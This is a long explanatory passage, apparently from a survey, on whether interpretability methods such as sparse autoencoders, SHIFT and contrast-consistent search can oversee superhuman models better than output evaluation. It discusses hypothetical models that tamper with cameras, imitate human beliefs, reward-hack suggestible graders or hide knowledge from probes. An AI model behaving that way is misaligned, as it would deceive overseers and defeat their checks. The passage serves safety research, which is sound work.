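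People interpret SAE features mostly by looking at the inputs that activate them and the outputs they promote. That amounts to evaluating behaviour again, with a feature in place of the whole model. Marks argued that, without better techniques, features are not inherently easier to understand than the behaviour of the model they came from. He described this as a reasonable intuition, not an airtight argument. He saw his own experiment, in which removing certain features corrected a biased classifier, as evidence against it.

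The reasoning can be laid out in three premises:

1. On every case that people can check, the feature for truth and the feature for human belief are active on the same inputs and promote the same outputs.
2. The overseer interprets a feature only from the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes.
3. On the cases where the features differ, the overseer cannot tell which answer is correct.

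The overseer therefore cannot tell which feature tracks the truth. Conversely, an overseer who could judge the disputed answers could identify the right feature by checking which one matched those judgments. This argument is a reduction, a mathematical term for showing that anyone who can solve one problem can also solve another.

Even if all three premises hold, the two tasks need not take the same amount of work. To identify the feature, the overseer only has to settle enough disputed cases to rule out the alternative. In the invented example, the two reporters disagree on 60 of the uncheckable statements. If a long investigation settled five of these and the feature for truth was right each time, the overseer could read the other 55 from that feature with almost no further work. So extraction may be only as hard as judging the easiest disputed cases, while output evaluation requires judging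 all of them. Extraction loses this advantage if no amount of work can settle any disputed case, or if the model contains further features that agree with the truth on the five but not on the rest.

### Cases that separate truth from belief

The first premise is false whenever people have cases in which human belief is wrong and the right answer is known. The 20 mislabeled statements become such cases if someone finds the errors and corrects the labels instead of discarding them. The translator then matches all 1,000 labels, while a simulator that reproduces the old errors matches only 980. Chess has many such cases, because computers have completely solved many endgames, including some that strong players misjudge. A coach could use these positions to tell a feature for "winning" from a feature for "looks winning to a grandmaster".

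Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe the same ambiguity in machine translation. A model has to translate an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish, where the article before the noun shows the doctor's gender. In their imaginary training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article. Sentences like those in the training data can't show whether the neuron responds to men, which is harmless, or to doctors, which would be a bias. To find out, the researcher has to test the neuron on other kinds of sentences, which is easy here because anyone can write one about a woman who is a doctor. For the features that matter most in a superhuman model, the equivalent test might require an answer that nobody has.

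Overseers can try to create test cases by giving some people more information than others. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person operating the SmartVault who tries to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could discover. The operator exploits one, while the watchers think of three others, find no sign that anyone used them, and conclude that nothing has happened. If the operator labels this example, a reporter that imitates the watchers will give an answer that contradicts the label.

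A reporter that imitates a more thorough watcher, one who checks all hundred weaknesses, would still pass the test, yet it would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could make harder tests possible by teaching people some of that physics. But Christiano and colleagues worry that the predictor would stay ahead, because it may gain knowledge through ordinary training with much less computation than it takes to explain that knowledge to people.

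Correcting human errors therefore rules out simulators of the people who made the errors, but not simulators of the people who corrected them. How serious this is depends on whether real networks contain a separate feature for what the best-informed people would believe, and whether training would select it over the feature for truth. The thought experiments can't settle these questions, but experiments on how training generalises provide some evidence.

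### What a feature does inside the model

The second premise leaves out everything that happens between a model's inputs and its outputs. Two features that are active on the same inputs may still depend on different earlier features and influence different later ones. Marks therefore wanted researchers to interpret features by their role in the network's computation. He was particularly hopeful about cases like the SmartVault, where the bad classifier's output always depends on features that represent the cameras. An overseer who found this dependence would have reason to be suspicious without knowing whether the diamond was safe in any particular case. Similarly, a feature for how knowledgeable the questioner is may reasonably affect the wording of an answer, but if it affects which answer the model gives, the model may be telling people what they are likely to believe.

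Researchers can also change a feature and see what else changes. In a prizewinning proposal by Abram Demski, the overseer makes the smallest change to the predictor's activations that reverses one of the reporter's answers. The overseer then reruns the rest of the computation and checks how the reporter's other answers change. If the feature represents the diamond's location, changing it should affect the other answers in ways that make sense, such as changing what a visitor to the vault would find. The Alignment Research Center noted that the idea makes most sense when the predictor literally reasons with a Bayes net, where it is clear which variables depend on which.

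A related test changes the evidence but not the facts. Suppose the overseer gives the predictor two situations that differ only in where the camera points. The diamond is equally safe in both, so a feature for its location should stay the same, while a feature for what a viewer believes may change. The overseer has to know only that the facts are the same in both situations, not what they are. This contradicts the reduction's conclusion, at least for simple simulators, but a feature for what someone with access to every sensor would believe could still pass.

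Evidence about a feature's role has to come from other features, which someone also has to interpret. This is harmless if those features represent things that people can check, such as cameras. The evidence is less helpful if those features are as unfamiliar as the original one, as Olah predicted for models past human level. The thief who tampers first also shows that a bad reporter may not have to depend on the predicted video, so an overseer who looked only for that dependence could miss it.

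Lee and colleagues propose general standards for evidence of this kind. They argue in a position paper that two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other relies on a fragile shortcut, and that an evaluation should distinguish them. They also argue that interpreting a model can count as evaluating it if the interpretation is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. That is, some experiment could prove it wrong, researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on slightly different inputs, and it correctly predicts how the model will behave in new conditions. Their claim differs from the reduction in that they say the two tasks serve the same purpose and complement each other, not that they are equally hard.

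They rate four families of methods against these conditions, and none meets all three. The ratings are judgements based on published work, not measurements. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two conditions. In one case the paper cites, researchers found a feature associated with refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Probes do better, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the rest. But reproducibility alone can't show whether a probe has found truth or human belief. Lee and colleagues point out that in the translation example, "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" are both reproducible interpretations, and only their different predictions about new sentences can decide between them. A probe trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 labels could find the feature for human belief every time.

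## The case that reading the internals is easier

If an overseer finds a feature for truth and a feature for human belief but can't tell which is which, one of the two still gives the right answer, whereas an overseer who sees only outputs has to work it out. People who expect reading internals to be easier argue that this advantage is large, and that overseers can sometimes use it without deciding which feature tracks the truth.

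### The model has already done the work

To check a superhuman model's answer from the outside, an overseer can redo the reasoning behind it or trust the model's own account of that reasoning. Redoing the reasoning takes abilities the overseer lacks, and the account may be incomplete or false. An overseer who reads the activations doesn't have to do either, provided the model worked out the fact in question while producing its answer. In the SmartVault example, the predictor has already worked out the fact, so the overseer only has to translate it into terms a human can understand.

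Part of this argument is a mathematical certainty. In a single pass through a network, the output y depends on the input only through the activations h of any complete layer along the way:

y = g(h)

Anyone who has a layer's activations can run the remaining layers to get the output, so the activations contain all the information in the output. The output rarely contains all the information in the activations, because many different activations lead to the same output. An overseer who can see both is therefore never worse informed than one who sees only the output. But the extra information may not be easy to read, just as an encrypted file contains its whole message but is unreadable without the key.

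The extra information matters most when the output may be deliberately misleading. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing a model for deceit through its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be of some use, but nobody should rely on them. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to deceive and many other faults. In 2025 he said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

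The head start disappears if the model's internals don't contain the fact. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that will look identical in every video, the predictor can forecast those videos without computing which stone is real. The model can also be wrong, and then even a perfect reading of its internals would give the overseer a wrong answer.

### When one bit is enough

The SmartVault's owner needs to know whether the camera is showing what is in the room. Christiano and colleagues point out that people understand perfectly well what this means. A question about the model's intentions would be harder to define. If the camera isn't showing what is there, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works or anything else about the model's internal state. Someone who judges the plan from the outside may have to discover how the tampering works, which an expert might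 need years to understand.

Even an imperfect reading could be useful. Suppose the search produces 1,000 plans, and 100 of them involve tampering that nobody can see. A probe flags 90 of these, along with 45 of the 900 plans without tampering. The owner discards all 135 without investigating them. Of the 865 plans left, 10 involve tampering, so the share has fallen from 10% to about 1.2%. The false alarms do little harm, since plenty of other plans remain.

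These numbers assume that the owner picks a plan at random. A search for the best-looking plan may rank the ten missed plans first. The example also assumes that the probe tracks the state of the room. A probe that had learned to track human belief would flag none of the 100, because people would think the diamond was safe in every case. The overseer has less to read when only one bit is needed, but still has to find the bit that tracks the room.

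### The trace that tampering leaves

Marks's idea of checking whether a classifier's answers depend on the cameras can avoid this difficulty in some settings. A classifier that reports what the cameras show has to represent the cameras on every input, but an honest classifier, which reports whether the diamond is in the vault, does not.

This difference exists even in ordinary scenes where nobody has touched a camera, so the overseer can look for it without any examples of successful tampering. The overseer also doesn't have to understand the attack, because even if a thief uses physics that no human knows, the target is still a camera, which people designed and can recognise. Marks looked for problems where a small amount of interpretability would remove a large amount of risk, and sensor tampering was the best he had found. He thought solving it would be almost as useful as solving the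 general problem of getting models to report what they know.

An honest classifier might also represent the cameras, because if it learns about the room from video, it may need to check that a camera is working before relying on the picture. Finding some dependence on the cameras would therefore not show which classifier the overseer has. The overseer would have to switch off the camera features and see where the answers change. The honest classifier's answers should change little in ordinary scenes, where assuming the camera works gives the right answer, while the other classifier's answers should change in all scenes. This test requires the overseer to have found all the relevant features. Researchers can try such ideas on a benchmark for tampering detection.

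### A classifier that confused gender with profession

Marks's evidence that this kind of oversight can work came from an experiment on a much simpler fault. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used short biographies labeled by profession and gender. They made an ambiguous set containing only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They then trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses in the ambiguous set, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model.

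On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched people's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time. Gender and profession point to the same answer for half of these biographies and to opposite answers for the other half. If the classifier gets all the agreeing cases right and follows gender in a share q of the conflicting ones, then

gender score = (1 + q)/2

profession score = 1 − q/2

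Both scores fit a q of about 0.75, meaning the classifier classified male nurses and female professors by gender roughly three times out of four.

Its behaviour on the ambiguous set could not have revealed this, because the set contains no male nurses or female professors. A pure gender classifier and a pure profession classifier would therefore produce the same labels on it. Testing on held-out biographies from the same set would not have helped either, because they would follow the same pattern.

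The researchers looked inside instead, with a method they call SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming). They used SAEs at 16 places in the model and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's success on the ambiguous set:

effect = log C(y|x) − log C₀(y|x)

C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives the correct label y for biography x, and C₀(y|x) is that probability with the feature switched off. Rerunning the model for every feature would have been slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the result is to small changes.

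They kept the 67 features with the largest effects and inspected each by hand, looking at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. Switching off these 55 raised the profession score to 89%. They then retrained the final linear layer on the same ambiguous biographies, which raised the score to 93%, the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining did not bring the bias back, presumably because little information about gender was left.

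Two comparisons suggest that both the features and the human judgements mattered. When the researchers used the balanced labels to choose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, the profession score was no higher than with the features chosen by hand. When they tried to apply SHIFT to individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them, and even neurons chosen using the balanced labels gave a profession score of only 76%.

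Someone who already suspected that gender was the problem could have exposed the fault from the outside by testing the model on a biography of a male nurse. With SHIFT, the researchers could discover what to suspect. One reader of Marks's proposal questioned whether they had done so using SHIFT alone, because the general text used to interpret the features presumably included people who break the pattern. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies would probably have been enough to interpret the features. For example, some features were active only on female pronouns, and it would be far-fetched to think they respond to those pronouns only when they refer to a nurse. He conceded that such alternatives could be harder to rule out in larger models with subtler faults.

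### Later tests of SHIFT

The team repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a model roughly 30 times as large. This time they inspected 46 features and judged 43 of them irrelevant. The table gives scores on the balanced set, where a gender score near 50% means the answers no longer depend on gender.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: gender | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: gender |
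|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Irrelevant features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Final layer then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Removing the features did more damage to Gemma's ability to recognise professions, but retraining repaired it. Switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect on either model.

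In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality by replacing the human judge with a language model. On Pythia, one SAE of a newer type did slightly better than the original 16. On Gemma-2-2B, their classifier for professors and nurses followed gender in only about 28% of the conflicting cases, by the same calculation as before, while the one Marks's team trained followed it in about 64%. Although both classifiers were trained on the same kind of ambiguous biographies, the first relied mainly on profession and the second mainly on gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that training details, such as how many examples the classifier processes at a time, affect how strongly it relies on gender.

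Because their classifier already relied mostly on profession, they reversed the task and treated profession as the unwanted concept. With the best SAE, the gender score rose from 64% to 83% and the profession score fell from 86% to 65%. SHIFT can therefore remove either concept, but people have to specify which one.

A more serious challenge came from a LessWrong post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*. Of the 55 features, 10 came from the model's embedding, where the model converts each word into numbers before combining it with any others. Switching off only these 10 gave a profession score of 85.6%. Another method in the post needs no SAE and deletes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies before training. This gave 93.7% with a classifier on an earlier layer of Pythia, as good as SHIFT with retraining, and 86.5% on the original experiment's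 layer.

Marks agreed that this simple method could match SHIFT on the task. He worried that SHIFT might have worked only because it effectively deleted gendered words, so it could fail wherever deletion fails. Switching off only the features outside the embedding still gave 84% accuracy overall, but 58.5% on the lowest-scoring of the four groups, compared with 76% for the full method. Marks called the evidence that SHIFT works more generally very weak. He noted, however, that SHIFT can reveal a problem that someone would have to know about beforehand to fix by deleting words.

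Related methods have had some success on other tasks. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off SAE features in Gemma-2-9B and reduced its stereotypes about race, gender and education without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked better for race and gender, but choosing them by correlation worked better for education.

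*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applied a similar idea to ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking features related to data artifacts improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. This suggests that the choice of features matters, though doctors already know much about what should and shouldn't predict death.

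None of these tests involved a superhuman model. *Aligned Training* (2026) still used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for its version of the benchmark derived from SHIFT. The LessWrong post also criticized researchers' focus on separating pairs such as gender and profession. According to the post, there was no known work that used SHIFT to separate the pairs that matter most for safety, such as doing what people want and doing what looks good to them.

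### What a superhuman model would change

The original experiment favoured SHIFT because the model was tiny, the unwanted concept was familiar, and the people inspecting the features knew which ones should be irrelevant to a person's profession.

A superhuman model would probably be far larger than today's models. Marks and colleagues regard training the SAEs as the main obstacle to using their method on bigger models, which is a matter of cost. The SAEs would also have to find the features that matter. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the SAEs had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

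People might also have no name for the unwanted concept. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests depend on concepts people already have and can overlook features that don't match any of them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that could help. It finds the unwanted direction from the changes that further training makes to a model's weights, so no one has to label the concept. The method then blocks the spurious correlation but leaves the concept available to the model.

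Knowing which features are irrelevant may be the hardest condition to replace. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease better than any doctor and relies on a scan pattern that doctors consider meaningless. The pattern could be an early sign of the disease that medicine has missed, or it could come from the type of scanner that hospitals use for their sickest patients. If the overseers remove every feature that seems irrelevant to them, they may remove the knowledge that makes the model superhuman. Patients' later outcomes could show which explanation is right, but only if the data include cases where the disease and the type of scanner don't coincide.

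Sensor tampering is an easier case for the overseer in this respect. However capable the model is, people know what a camera is and that whether a diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what the camera shows.

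## Whether training on checkable cases carries over to uncheckable ones

A probe adds little on answers that people can already check and is most useful on those they can't, where nobody can supply labels to train it. It therefore has to learn either from easier cases that people can check, in the hope that it stays accurate on harder ones (easy-to-hard generalization), or from the hard cases without labels (unsupervised elicitation). Much of the dispute depends on how well these methods work. If the probe is accurate on the hard cases, an overseer can use what the model has worked out without redoing it. If it tracks human belief or something irrelevant instead, the overseer still has to judge the disputed answers one by one.

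### Finding truth by its consistency

The best-known attempt to do without labels is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They start with yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turn each into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They record the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" statement they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement, training minimises the average of

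loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Although the formula contains no labels, Burns and colleagues expected it to identify truth because they thought few other features in a language model would be as consistent.

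Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%, so the probe could be right when the output was wrong. The researchers still used labels to decide which of the probe's outputs meant "true", because swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change a consistent probe's loss. They chose whichever reading scored better on the test set, though they described a way to avoid this in principle.

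A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency does not single out truth. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose the probe gives

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

Both terms of the loss are then zero, so the probe gets a perfect score without any information about the answer. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a linear probe could express it.

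Farquhar and colleagues then showed that training does find some of them. They used Chinchilla to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many CCS probes separated the two words perfectly instead. In another test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

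A subtler test involved identifying the topic of a text. Alice answered the sample questions correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Almost half gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods were less affected.

These results are a problem for oversight because someone who believes a statement normally disbelieves its negation, so a human simulator passes the consistency test as well as a direct translator does. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same weakness, since a powerful model can represent the beliefs of many people and groups. Their experiments are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the researchers concede that the probe in the film-review test may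 have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.

They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction along which activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods made similar predictions. Both apparently find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which is often the right answer on ordinary test sets.

### Probes on models trained to err

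Labels can direct a probe away from such distractions, but only on labelled cases. To find out what happens on unlabelled cases, researchers need a model whose errors they understand. Peter Hase, an interpretability researcher, said in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that tests with planted behaviour, like the auditing game at OpenAI, are attracting more attention.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) planted errors by fine-tuning eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions. Each of the resulting 96 models answers correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and follows a wrong rule when it mentions "Bob". For addition, the wrong rule is to accept a result only if it equals the correct sum with its first digit increased by one.

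Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output is correct. A probe could learn to track either the right answer or the model's upcoming output, so they used Bob's prompts to tell which it had learned. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The team scored each probe by how often it would rank a random true example above a random false one, a measure known as AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. They then calculated

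share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. In the hardest test, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79. That is 75% of the way from floor to ceiling, calculated from unrounded scores. When the questions didn't get harder, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

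Labels on easy questions were enough to recover most of the right answers to hard ones from models trained to give wrong answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that extraction can work where outputs fail. CCS, which uses no labels, did less well, recovering 54% when it learned from the same easy questions. The advantage of not needing labels is that a method can learn from hard questions too, but when CCS learned from all the questions, its recovery fell to 15%. The choice of layer also mattered, since probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

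Bob's errors follow simple rules that brief training added to a model that already had the relevant knowledge. This training changed the model only slightly. When it could change every weight, the best method's recovery was 69% rather than 76%. The experiment also separates truth from the model's output but not from human belief. People know the answers to all of these questions, so a human simulator would have passed as easily as a direct translator.

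### Weak models in the place of people

Mallen and colleagues trained their probes on correct labels, but people who oversee a superhuman model will make mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, errors included. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Their measure is

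gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that only imitated its supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Unlike a probe, this method retrains the whole model and uses its answers. It is still relevant to extraction because the weak labels are meant to bring out what the strong model has already learned. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

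The team also tried chess puzzles, where supervising through a chain of increasingly strong models worked best. No method worked well on every task. Recovery was particularly poor in predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, the task most like output evaluation. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

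### Three ways in which test sets flatter the methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that results like these may be too optimistic because, in the usual test sets, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these properties and tested prompting methods and probes on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. To test easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

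To create a feature that could compete with truth, the researchers used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, which they had picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion is the most relevant of these to oversight, because it resembles the human beliefs that a probe might learn by mistake.

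The same thing happened with rival features that the researchers had not added. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked the comments' toxicity at least as closely as their explicitness. The prompt stated the question clearly in both cases.

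An overseer looking for rare misbehaviour will have mostly harmless examples, and perhaps no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers, which doesn't use the command data, reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Imbalance did not always hurt on the maths problems, where the team was surprised to find that CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right. Both did much worse when every solution was right.

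To test the methods on questions without a definite answer, the team mixed the maths problems with political value judgements. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but every method was about equally confident on both. The team's blog post on the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, while some unsupervised methods learned only to tell maths from politics.

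The team tried two remedies. The first adds the CCS loss on hard cases to an ordinary loss on easy, labeled ones. The CCS loss should pick out features that are prominent in the hard cases, and the labels should rule out the irrelevant ones. The second combines up to 256 probes in the hope that at least one tracks truth, and weights each by its performance on the easy cases or its agreement with the other probes. An ensemble of PCA probes avoided tracking the political leaning of the politicians' statements, but not the toxicity of the comments. Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique performed reliably well on any of the three challenges.

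They also tried an earlier remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to cancel out prominent distractions. It did not appreciably improve results when the professor's opinion was in the prompt. They did not test methods that retrain the model, so the weak-to-strong results might hold up better.

The probe that follows the professor may be the most worrying of these failures for an overseer. Without correct labels for the hard cases, the overseer would see confident, consistent answers that agree with experts.

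### Telling the model who is grading it

Another approach to unreliable labels is to tell the model how unreliable they are. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026), each training example includes a description of the evaluator. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The method changes how the model answers without reading its activations. If it worked on uncheckable questions, outputs would be more trustworthy and overseers would need probes less.

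In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Each training prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", which ranged from 33% to 100%. The model earned more reward for approving wrong answers when the evaluator was more suggestible. The researchers then tested it with a suggestibility of 0%. Half of the users' answers were wrong, so a model that approved everything would score 50% in both columns.

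| Training | Wrong answers approved, as a share of all problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct descriptions combine six training runs that learned to use the description with three that kept approving wrong answers.

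The other experiment trained a model on political texts written from four partisan viewpoints, each with a matching description, and then asked it for unbiased answers. The model scored 64.8% on even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions. The original model, which had never seen the partisan texts, scored 82.0%, so the method offset only part of the loss caused by the biased training. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the texts, and it may have favoured a familiar style.

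The arithmetic result is less relevant to uncheckable questions than it looks, because the training required researchers who knew the right answers. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for approving it, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. The truthful response therefore earned more with about half of the evaluators in training, and the model could learn that its advantage grew as suggestibility fell. No evaluator could provide such examples for a question that nobody can answer.

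Harris and colleagues also worry that a model might ignore an ideal evaluator it considers implausible. They still expect descriptions to have some influence, and argue that describing flawed feedback accurately is easier than giving flawless feedback.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong feature

A probe can fail because the model lacks the knowledge or because the probe reads the wrong feature. In the invented example with 200 uncheckable statements, the human simulator got 140 right. A direct translator could get the same score if the model itself were wrong about 60 of them.

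The simulator is less useful than the translator. People would make all 60 of the simulator's errors anyway, so it adds nothing to their judgement. At least some of the translator's errors would probably be ones that people wouldn't make.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by training another probe on correct labels for the hard cases. If that probe also fails, the model may lack the information or store it in a form the probe can't extract. Burns, Ye and colleagues add that a model may be able to judge a statement but not do so when processing it. If the second probe succeeds, the information was present and the first probe missed it. In Bob's prompts, probes trained on correct labels scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 they scored in Alice's. The other probes therefore failed mostly because they didn't extract information that was present.

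Similarly, the easy-to-hard probe on the smaller Llama model scored only 0.67 on the computer commands, but CCS reached 0.75 on the same model when safe and malicious examples were balanced, so at least part of the shortfall came from the probe. Comparing probes this way is imperfect, because a probe with enough labels can learn a task from the words in the input, as the film-review probe did on BERT with random weights. An overseer of a superhuman model also can't make this comparison on questions that nobody can answer.

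A stronger model should have fewer gaps in its knowledge, and the evidence on size so far is encouraging. Recovery rose with model capability in the hardest of Mallen and colleagues' tests, and the easy-to-hard probe on computer commands did much better on the larger Llama. But a stronger model may also represent human beliefs more clearly, which would make the wrong feature easier to find. Canavan and colleagues tested the professor's opinion only on the smaller Llama, so their results can't show whether its influence grows or shrinks with model size.

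### What the stand-ins leave out

Scoring these experiments requires correct answers, so they all use questions that someone can answer. Mallen and colleagues call a sum hard if its smaller number is large, and a question about a city hard if the city is small. Such questions are harder than the ones in training but still within human ability.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues give two reasons their setup is probably too easy. First, a superhuman model will probably have prominent features for how people think, because human behaviour is useful to predict. GPT-4 may have had no comparable feature for a small model's mistakes, and so less opportunity to imitate them. Second, GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, which may have made its abilities easier to bring out. Knowledge that no human has would not appear in such text, so it may be harder to bring out.

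For these reasons, success with stand-ins is weak evidence of success with superhuman models. None of the models had an incentive to conceal information, and Canavan and colleagues explicitly exclude AI systems that interfere with attempts to read them. Failure with stand-ins is not conclusive either, because a stronger model might represent truth more clearly than an 8-billion-parameter one, and better training methods might find that representation.

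A probe is supposed to reveal what the model knows, but researchers score it against what is true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that researchers have no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. When a probe contradicts the accepted answer, a researcher can't always tell whether the probe or the model is wrong.

Solved chess endgames could bring the experiments closer to the superhuman case. Researchers could train a probe on a strong engine using grandmasters' judgements, then test it on the endgames that grandmasters misjudge.

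## Whether people can learn a stronger model's concepts

A probe for truth targets a concept people can already name, but a superhuman model may also rely on concepts that people lack. People could get around this by learning those concepts from the model, so that they can follow reasoning that uses them and perhaps judge the outputs themselves.

### Using a model as a microscope

Olah's team at OpenAI called the most ambitious version of this idea "microscope AI". People would train a model to predict some body of data, inspect its internals to find out what it had learned about the world, and then make their own decisions. According to Hubinger, Olah likes to use Google Translate as an example. People normally use it to translate text, but a microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge inside it.

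The model wouldn't propose plans, so an overseer would have none to evaluate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on Hubinger's post that a model can't use its outputs to manipulate people if it doesn't consider the consequences of those outputs. He also hoped that researchers would go beyond extracting features, because making plans requires knowing how the features relate, for example which causes which. Olah expected microscopes to be less competitive than AI agents that act directly, and put more hope in other uses of interpretability.

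Go was an early test. When Filan reviewed the post, players had been able to use open-source programs stronger than AlphaGo for a couple of years. They had learned a great deal from the programs' outputs, including which corner sequences favour which player and how each move changes the chances of winning. Filan knew of nothing they had learned from the internals. As far as he knew, people couldn't even say whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the only part of Go with a satisfactory theory. He couldn't tell whether the microscope approach had failed or hardly anyone had tried it.

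### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

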